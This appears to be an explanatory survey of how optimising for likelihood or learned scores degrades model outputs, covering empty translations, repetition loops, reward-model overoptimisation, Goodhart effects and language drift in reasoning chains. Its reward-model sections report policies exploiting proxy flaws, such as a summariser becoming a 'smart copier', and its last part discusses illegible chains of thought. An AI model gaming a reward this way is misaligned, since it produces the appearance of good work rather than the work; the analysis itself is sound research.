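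These results show that some small changes alter human judgements too, and that a search against a robust network can find them, so the failure looks less peculiar to machines. But a robust network still doesn't draw its category boundaries where people do. Reznik and colleagues searched for images to which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". They used an image generator to keep the pictures from turning into static, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

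On images designed to make them disagree with another model, the four classifiers matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other people matched at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' rates were near 50% partly because the two classifiers being compared always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them had to match each person's choice. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in the search. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on the same images, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

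## The most probable output of a generative model

A generative model defines a probability distribution over whole sentences or images. People can search for its most probable output, called the mode, much as an attacker searches for the input that a classifier gets most wrong. Sampling instead draws outputs at random, in proportion to their probability. When outputs are long or detailed, the mode can look nothing like a typical sample, even if the model has learned its training distribution perfectly.

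### Why the likeliest outcome almost never happens

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every toss. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, at 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads and only one with 100. The sequences with 50 to 70 heads have a total probability of about 97%. Someone who had tossed the coin 100 times every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have seen all 100 tosses land heads.

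Continuous quantities behave the same way. A point drawn from a 10,000-dimensional standard Gaussian has 10,000 coordinates, each drawn independently from the standard bell curve, which peaks at zero. The density is highest where every coordinate is zero. But the square of each coordinate averages 1, so the point's squared distance from the peak is about 10,000 and its distance is about 100. More than 99% of samples lie at a distance between 98 and 102 from the peak.

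The density at the peak is about 10²¹⁷¹ times the density at a distance of 100. But the region within 100 of the peak has about 10³⁰¹⁰ times the volume of the region within 50, so almost no samples land within 50 of the peak.

In both examples the mode is also unusually plain. It is one result repeated 100 times, or 10,000 zeros, without the variation that real samples have.

### Empty translations

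A translation model calculates a translation's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, including a last one that marks the end of the sentence. Each extra token lowers the product. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used this fact to find a model's most probable translation exactly, with a search that dropped any partial translation once its probability fell below that of the most probable complete one found so far.

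"On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors: Cat Got Your Tongue?" (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used exact search to find a model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, including almost all those longer than 40 tokens, that translation was empty. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Beam search, the usual approximate method, keeps only the best few partial translations at each step. When it kept ten, it scored 30.3 and never returned an empty translation, because it usually failed to find the most probable one.

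Stahlberg and Byrne call this a serious model error. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, reply that the mode is a poor summary of what a model has learned. They drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from their own models, and these covered on average only 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the languages. Because the probability is spread so thinly, they consider the mode "essentially arbitrary". The samples matched the lengths and word patterns of human translations reasonably well and were rarely empty.

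Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode, or most probable output. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 equally common bad outputs instead. A perfect model gives each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so the mode is good as long as ε is below one third. If the task is instead to write an abstract for a scientific paper, with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good answers and again 10 bad ones, the mode is bad unless ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model would therefore have a bad mode, yet sampling from it would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion attempts.

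Their measurements fit this account. In a Chinese-to-English model, the probability of an empty translation fell as sentences got longer, but much more slowly than the probability of any one full translation must. The most probable translation was empty for 57.7% of sentences. For LLaMA-7B, a general language model, the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of prompts, compared with only 16% and 7.7% for two versions finetuned on complete replies. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the length of the translation, at up to 12 tokens, the most probable translations were nearly always fluent if they were long enough.

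So any accurate model gives each good translation a low probability, because there are so many of them. But a perfect model trained on data without blank translations would give the empty translation no probability. Any probability it does get must come from noise in the data or from model error, and these experiments don't separate the two. Model error probably contributes, because the share of sentences for which the empty translation was most probable varied from 25.8% to 51.8% among Stahlberg and Byrne's models. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original, the most probable ones were still much too short.

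### Repetition

In open-ended writing, searching for probable text tends to produce repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue thousands of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Perplexity in the table is e raised to the average loss per token, so a value of 12 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

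| How the text was chosen | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token each time (greedy decoding) | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the top 95% of probability | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Human text is far less predictable than the text a search finds. Holtzman and colleagues also found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. Wider beam searches were less repetitive mainly because their outputs were shorter. With 64 or more candidates, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately, much like the translation model.

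Some of this would happen even with a perfect model. For example, greedy decoding from a perfect model of the biased coin gives heads every time. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human language is similar because people avoid stating the obvious. They therefore think larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Continuing a loop may also be the correct prediction, since a document that has repeated a line fifty times will probably repeat it again.

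Errors in learning also contribute to looping. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it was trained to imitate. On competition mathematics problems with greedy decoding, the small model looped in 30% of its responses and the larger one in 4%. If the small model had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly, it would not have looped much more often than the teacher.

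One of their explanations is that the student spreads the probability of a hard step over several alternatives, which can leave an easier step as the most probable. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the student can't distinguish the correct step from four other plausible ones, it minimises its training loss by giving each of the five a probability of 14%. Restating the fact keeps its 30%, so greedy decoding picks it again and again. The loop comes from the student's error, because greedy decoding from the teacher would have made progress.

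### Cartoons and blurred photographs

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered this process toward images of high probability density. When they began steering while the image was still very noisy, the result was blank. Starting at moderate noise produced images that looked like cartoons, although the training data contained none, and starting at low noise produced blurred photographs.

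For a model trained on CIFAR-10, none of the 512 ordinary samples at each noise level had a higher density than these images. The method finds the exact peak only for Gaussian data, so even denser images may exist. Blurring real photographs of faces always raised their density. Across 1,344 photographs with different amounts of blur, density had a 97% correlation with how little information the picture held, measured by the size of its compressed file.

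The Gaussian example suggests why. A person's hair can fall in so many slightly different ways that each exact arrangement has a low density. Smoothing out the strands is like moving toward the point where all the coordinates are zero. Even a perfect model of photographs could therefore have its highest density at images no camera would produce.

The preference for images with little detail is probably mostly a property of such distributions, because it appears in several models and datasets and the Gaussian has it with no error at all. The cartoon style is harder to attribute, since nobody knows the true density of photographs and so nobody can check how far the model's density departs from it. The location of the peak also depends on the coordinates. If one describes a Gaussian sample only by its distance from zero, the density peaks at about 100. (The dispute over what a "maximally facelike"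 image would look like often concerns a classifier's score instead, which can peak somewhere else entirely.)

### Sampling, truncation and length correction

Sampling avoids a bad mode because it returns each output only as often as its probability implies. But when many different errors are possible, sampling often produces at least one of them, even if each is rare. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. The most probable story has no misspellings, but a sampled story has ten on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. GPT-2 similarly gave thousands of unsuitable tokens a tiny probability each, and plain sampling picked one often enough to make the text incoherent.

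Truncation removes these tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, such as 0.95. Another setting, temperature, divides all the scores before softmax. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most probable tokens, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

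Truncation can also trap a model in a loop, as Chen and Wang (2026) show in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token sentence, and each token has a 95% chance of continuing the loop. Plain sampling then has a 40% chance of leaving the loop during each repetition. With top-p at 0.9, the repeating token exceeds the threshold by itself, so the sampler discards every alternative and the loop can't end. Chen and Wang fed eleven open models up to 200 copies of a sentence or other short text. Under top-p 0.9, 71% to 100% of the loops had become inescapable by the last ten repetitions, compared with none under plain sampling.

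Developers can lower the scores of tokens that would extend a repetition. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage. It roughly halved the loop rate in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, but it ignores matches that cross line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, so short lines can keep repeating. Chen and Wang added a penalty based on the number of repetitions, which cut the number of loops in 1,800 lists, tables and similar outputs from 167 to 34. Cruder penalties cause other errors. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a strong penalty changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus" because the model had already used the normal wording.

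For translation, the usual remedy is to divide the log probability by the length. If each of 40 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a log probability of −8.9, which is lower than the −6.9 of an empty translation with a probability of one in a thousand. Dividing by the number of tokens, including the end marker, leaves the empty translation at −6.9 but raises the full one to about −0.2. On the sentences for which Stahlberg and Byrne could run the search, dividing by length raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. Beam search without the correction still scored slightly higher, at 37.0.

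### Loops in current models

Reasoning models have made looping a practical problem again, because their long chains of thought often revisit earlier steps. Every open reasoning model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperature, though larger models in a family looped less. Models also looped more on harder problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the small model's responses were still much longer than its teacher's, so Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap.

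Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, collected 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, such as calculating square roots to many digits and solving logical paradoxes. Claude Opus 4.1, with extended thinking and default settings, looped on 4.7% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3%. A small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, looped on 62%. The two commercial models never looped on ordinary competition problems. Duan and colleagues also found that models often repeated the same reasoning in different words before they began repeating themselves exactly.

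Those commercial models are from 2025, but developers still warn about the problem in some newer ones. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 because lower values may cause looping, particularly in complex mathematics. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation says the model ignores user-set temperatures, so users can't choose near-greedy decoding. Loops also occur at default settings. Chen and Wang found them in 21% of structured outputs from Qwen3-4B and 16% from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0% and 7% of prose outputs.

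Very high temperatures cause the opposite failure. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, tested 29 open models. At one point in a story by Llama-3.1-8B, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens that top-p allowed from 4 to 51,845. At temperature 2, top-p produced word salad from the first paragraph. Software agents built on Qwen3.5-9B fixed none of 100 bugs with top-p at that temperature, but fixed 51 when the researchers switched to a rule whose set of allowed tokens does not grow with temperature. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the sampler caused the nonsense.

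At temperature 1, the choice of truncation rule made little difference. When models could end their output with an end marker, 90% to 93% of their long outputs stayed coherent and didn't end in a loop. When Roush and colleagues disabled the end marker and forced the models to generate 16,000 tokens, quality fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5 under every truncation rule they used.

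## Training a model to maximise a learned score

Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a second neural network, which serves as a proxy for people's judgement. This training may push the model's replies outside the second network's training distribution, where a high score is weak evidence that the reply is good.

### The reward model and the penalty

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described an early version of a procedure that is now very common. They had GPT-2 write four continuations of a passage and asked a person to pick the best one. They then trained a copy of the language model, called a reward model, to give each continuation a single number, its reward. Softmax turns the four rewards into probabilities, and training raised the probability of the continuation the person had picked. With rewards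 of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, the first continuation would have a probability of 61%.

They call the model that does the writing the policy. It writes a continuation, receives a reward and shifts probability toward whatever scored well. Ziegler and colleagues also charged it for moving away from the original model:

training score = reward − β × ln(policy's probability of the text / original probability)

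Averaged over the trained model's own texts, the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the trained model to the original. For summaries of news articles, β was 0.1. A model that always gave an answer which the original gave one time in a million would then lose 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), or about 1.4 points. The rewards were scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs, so only an answer with an unusually high reward would make up for that loss.

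The penalty keeps the writing varied and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is reliable. In two of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked people to judge only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid. They write that maximising a sentiment classifier's score without the penalty would produce incoherent text.

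### One best text

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work out where this training would end if it ran to completion. Without a penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy keeps every text that the original model could write and reweights it:

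new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the original model writes one piece of gibberish once in a million replies, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 3 points above everything else. The best policy produces the gibberish in about 20 of every million replies when β is 1, but in 77% of replies when β is 0.2. The penalty protects against the reward model's mistakes only when the penalty is large compared with those mistakes.

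The result without a penalty meets the definition of inevitable degeneration only if training reaches the exact optimum. Even then, the output is constant only for a given prompt, and it need not be nonsense, since a model could always give the same correct answer to the same sum.

Real training can collapse even when the theorem doesn't require it. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum version of the paper, describes a model that received 1 point if its text contained the word "Paris". Many ordinary sentences would have received that point, and further mentions added nothing, but the model still ended up mentioning Paris as often as possible.

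Commenters on the forum post dispute whether collapse onto one text is a fault. One argues that a model should usually give the answer that looks best, and that developers who want variety should reward it directly. This commenter considers the penalty useful mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Another doubts that people will ever give reliable feedback on something as complex as telling the truth, and so sees staying close to existing text as an important safeguard. Both see errors in the reward as a reason to limit how fast or how far the policy moves.

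### How true reward rises and then falls

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

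They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies to a prompt and the proxy picks its favourite. The weights don't change, but the chosen replies follow a different distribution from ordinary ones, with a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. In reinforcement learning, the weights do change, and the KL divergence grows as training continues. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

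best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are numbers fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the size of the penalty. In both formulas, true reward starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where true reward is 1.25.

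| Replies to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first hundred replies, and a developer choosing among that many would stop before true reward starts to fall. True reward would fall back to its starting level only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion replies.

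Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher true reward and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher true reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy therefore did not exploit the proxy's flaws any sooner, though the study compared only two policy sizes.

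Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the proxy being used outside its training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, it may learn to keep raising the score as answers get longer, without limit. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data. They report seeing overlong answers in other experiments.

This is strong evidence of a tendency, because the same curve fits proxies that differ a thousandfold in size. However, the "gold" score used as the truth in these experiments came from another reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, and that model could have its own blind spots. A falling gold score also doesn't show that the replies had become meaningless, since answers that were merely too long could lower it.

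In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it worked much like stopping training early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. The penalty can also hinder learning, because a model must leave its original distribution to learn something new, and a uniform penalty discourages useful departures as well as harmful ones. *Ignore the KL Penalty! (2025)* trained GPT-2 on simple arithmetic and identified "critical tokens", where the task required decisions outside the pretraining distribution. Relaxing the penalty at those tokens helped the model explore.

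### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when selecting for an imperfect score should stop helping. They treat the score as a sum:

score = V + X

where V is the true value of a reply and X is the reward model's error. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow the standard bell curve. Neither is more likely than the other to be the source of a high score, so among replies that score t, V averages t/2. Half of the apparent gain is luck, but a higher score still means a better reply. If the error is more variable, with a variance of 4, V averages only t/5, which still rises with t.

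The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the chance that X exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. The chance of an error above 10 is then one in a thousand, while the chance of a true value above 10 is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Nearly every reply that scores above 10 is therefore an ordinary reply with a large error. V averages about 0.3 among these replies, and about 0.03 among replies that score above 100. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that as the required score rises, the average true value falls back to what it would be without selection.

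A KL penalty can't prevent this, because a policy can gain a lot of reward from very rare outputs. With the same 1/x³ error, one reply in a billion has an error above 1,000. Raising that frequency to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average score and produces a KL divergence of only 0.013. Raising the frequency of errors above one million to one in a million adds the same 1.5 with a divergence of 0.00003. If the error followed a bell curve instead, raising the frequency of errors above 1,000 to one in a thousand would require a divergence of about 500.

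The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case true value might grow too. They also point out that a bounded reward rules out the problem, although capping the reward can cause other errors, such as leaving a stock-trading program with no incentive to avoid very large losses.

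El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish optimisation that becomes useless from optimisation that becomes harmful. They study a goal whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error in the measure is exponentially distributed, stricter selection improves the goal up to a point and then makes no difference. If the error follows a power law, such as 1/x³, the goal improves and then declines to where it started. By their estimate for power-law errors, a measure that has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal is safe for picking the top 14% of options, but not for picking a much smaller share. Picking the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

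### When mediocre replies have the largest errors

These results assume that the error is independent of the true value, V. Kwa and colleagues give an example without that independence in which selection fails even though the error has a light tail. In their example, V follows the standard bell curve. The error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise.

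A reply can reach a score of 10 by being truly worth 10, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Or it can be mediocre and have an error of 9 or more, which is only 4.5 standard deviations and has a probability of about three in a million. The mediocre replies win easily. V averages about 0.6 among replies that score 10, and it approaches 1, the top of the noisy range, as the required score rises. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but in either case the true value stops improving while the score keeps rising.)

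El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that dependence between the error and the goal can be much worse than this. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are more common for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice on two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked light-tailed, except for one ambiguous result with Starling on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at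 a KL divergence of 13.35. These reward models therefore seem to lack the enormous errors, exploitable at low KL divergence, that catastrophic Goodhart requires, although no search can cover every possible sequence.

If a reward model's errors have light tails and are independent of true reward, true reward should keep rising, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the errors are not independent, since the features that fool a reward model may also make a reply worse. An overlong answer, for example, gets a higher score for its length but wastes the reader's time. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

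### From broken sentences to goblins

Heavily optimising a crude reward can produce obviously nonsensical text. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, warn that a model trained only to avoid toxic text might end up repeating a single meaningless but harmless sequence. They trained a small GPT-2 on several simple rewards. In one task, a 40-token text earned a point if a classifier judged its sentiment positive. The last column of the table gives the number of different words in a text divided by its total words.

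| Training for positive sentiment | Judged positive | KL divergence from original | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Reward only | 100% | 80.07 | 0.27 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 98% | 5.98 | 0.85 |

When the ratio of distinct words to total words is 0.27, a 40-word text contains only about 11 distinct words. The runs with the penalty had almost none of this repetition, and their success rate was only 2 percentage points lower. But those runs also used a different training algorithm, one that limits the size of each change to the model, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

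Training for negative sentiment with the reward alone also reached 100%, but the share of different words stayed at 0.83. The KL divergence was 70, nearly as large as before. Moving far from the original model therefore doesn't always lead to repetition within a text, although the negative texts did become more similar to one another.

The printed samples come from two other tasks, in which the model earned a point for using a particular word. When the word was "amazing", the reward-only model wrote largely ungrammatical strings such as "so amazing and amazing". When it was "WikiLeaks", one sample began like a news report and then repeated "committee chair" until it ended. Repeating that phrase neither raised nor lowered the reward. With the penalty, the "amazing" samples were ordinary sentences about a recipe, a story idea and some videos, among other things.

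A flawed reward had a much milder effect on some of OpenAI's recent models, which developed a habit of using goblins, gremlins and similar creatures as metaphors (OpenAI, *Where the goblins came from*, 2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

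OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these creatures higher. Developers applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions grew in nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI suggests that the mentions also spread because some model outputs became training examples for later finetuning. A search of GPT-5.5's finetuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

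In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had that personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that, as a stopgap, OpenAI instructed its coding tool never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

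The goblins are exaggerated style. A metaphor about a goblin in a computer program still means something, and OpenAI noticed the habit through complaints and staff reports rather than a collapse in test scores. "Committee chair" repeated to the end of a text is nonsense. In both cases a reward favoured a feature and training produced too much of it, but only the text around "WikiLeaks" became incoherent. OpenAI's account doesn't include a measure of how far the Nerdy reward moved the model, so the comparison can't show how much more training would have been needed to break its sentences.

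### Refreshing the score

Developers can reduce over-optimisation by collecting new human judgements of the policy's latest outputs and retraining the reward model on them. This brings the new outputs inside the reward model's training distribution. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, true reward rises by

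β × d × ln k

With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 10, a single reward model would leave true reward at 0.8. Replacing it once, halfway through, would add 0.4 × 10 × ln 2, or 2.8. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must eventually fail, because it predicts that true reward rises without limit as the reward model is replaced more often. Under the estimate, replacing the reward model also doesn't change the part of the loss that comes from ordinary noise in the labels.

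Ziegler and colleagues had labellers compare policies trained with and without fresh labels for the reward model. The labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels in about two thirds of comparisons for summaries, but fresh labels made no clear difference for cheerful or vivid continuations, perhaps because those tasks need so little data.

Fresh labels can't correct a mistake that the labellers make. Training maximised what the labellers rewarded, and the refreshed summarising policy became what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copied sentences as a quick way to judge accuracy. The summaries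 were dull but mostly accurate, with 26 of 30 for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news making only claims that the source supported.

Whether training against a learned score makes the output worse depends on the score as much as on the amount of training. If the score's errors have light tails and are unrelated to quality, even hard optimisation should keep improving the output. If the errors have heavy tails or favour worse replies, optimisation helps only up to a point, and going further can undo the gains. Refreshing the reward model allows further improvement, as long as the new labels identify the fault. OpenAI's reuse of goblin-filled outputs for finetuning instead passed the fault on to the next model. The broken sentences came from a small model trained without any of these protections, which spent thousands of rounds maximising a fixed reward that ignored almost everything about the text.

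## Rewarding only the final answer and the drift of language

A developer can avoid the errors of a learned score by using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores only the final answer. A flattering style can't raise that reward, but a clear argument and a garbled one get the same reward if both end in the right answer.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a common training method of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 responses to each question. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 responses are right and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A right response then has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training raises or lowers the probability of every token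 in a response according to that response's advantage.

An odd phrase in a right response therefore gets the same push as the step that solved the problem. If the phrase has no effect on the answer, these pushes cancel out on average, but they rarely cancel exactly in a small group. Suppose that, by chance, two of the right responses and two of the wrong ones contain it. The net push is then 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = 2.3 upward. The reward does not correct such accidents, so the wording can drift. The wording can also change because an unusual phrasing helps the model reach right answers.

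### Bots that stopped writing English

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained bots to divide up books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each bot (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, *Deal or No Deal?*). The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people and then practised negotiating for points. When both bots in a pair kept learning, their messages moved away from human language. Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reprints a transcript in which one bot ends almost every message by repeating "to me". It also quotes a report in The Atlantic that such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal.

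SiliconANGLE (2017) quotes the Facebook researcher Dhruv Batra as saying there was "no reward to sticking to English language". Batra suggested that bots might invent codewords, such as repeating a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) described the bots as hardly using a language. Their successful deals don't show whether they were, because bots that practise together could learn a habitual way of dividing the items without using the messages.

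Lewis and colleagues prevented most of the change by keeping one bot fixed and adding a round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The trained bot then averaged 7.1 points, while its fixed partner averaged 4.2. The trained bot's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model, learned to reason from rewards for correct answers and for formatting its reasoning separately from its answer. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The training did include a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, with a very small β of 0.001. But the developers updated the reference model to the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty could keep the wording close to that of a recent version but not to that of the original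 model.

For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added examples of readable reasoning and a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. They tested this reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, whose language became steadily less consistent during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward made little difference to mathematics scores and slightly lowered coding scores.

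Text that mixes two languages still makes sense to someone who reads both. *Think Natively* (2025) describes an even milder case, in a small model trained to reason in several languages. Without a reward for using the intended language, the model's accuracy rose and it answered every question in English. Its choice of language, which was no longer rewarded, had shifted to one it already wrote fluently.

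### Does unreadable reasoning do any work?

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reprints a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." A commenter on the LessWrong post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes o3, another OpenAI model, writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient code, since it repeats a word for no apparent reason. They suggest that o3's style drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person.

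Jose (2025), in *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, used GPT-4o to grade how hard it was to read the reasoning of models including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found seemingly nonsensical passages inside otherwise valid reasoning, and removing them considerably lowered the models' accuracy. This suggests that the passages helped the models reach correct answers.

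The results for R1 depended on which company was running the model. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, using Jose's code on 100 difficult science questions with three attempts at each. Jose had accessed R1 through Targon, and nostalgebraist used Novita. A higher score means less readable reasoning.

| Company running R1 | Average score | Scores of 7 or more | Right answers | Wrong answers |
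|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. On the questions where Targon's version wrote the least readable reasoning, it was wrong 78% of the time, and Novita's version was wrong 48% of the time. Both companies apparently ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so the cause is unclear, but Targon's version was probably faulty. If so, much of the gibberish attributed to R1 came from how Targon ran the model and not from the model's training.

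Jose found this convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. But Jose still defends the finding that models make some use of unreadable text, and thinks the Qwen results are probably less sensitive to the choice of company. In a further test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, readability correlated very little with accuracy overall.

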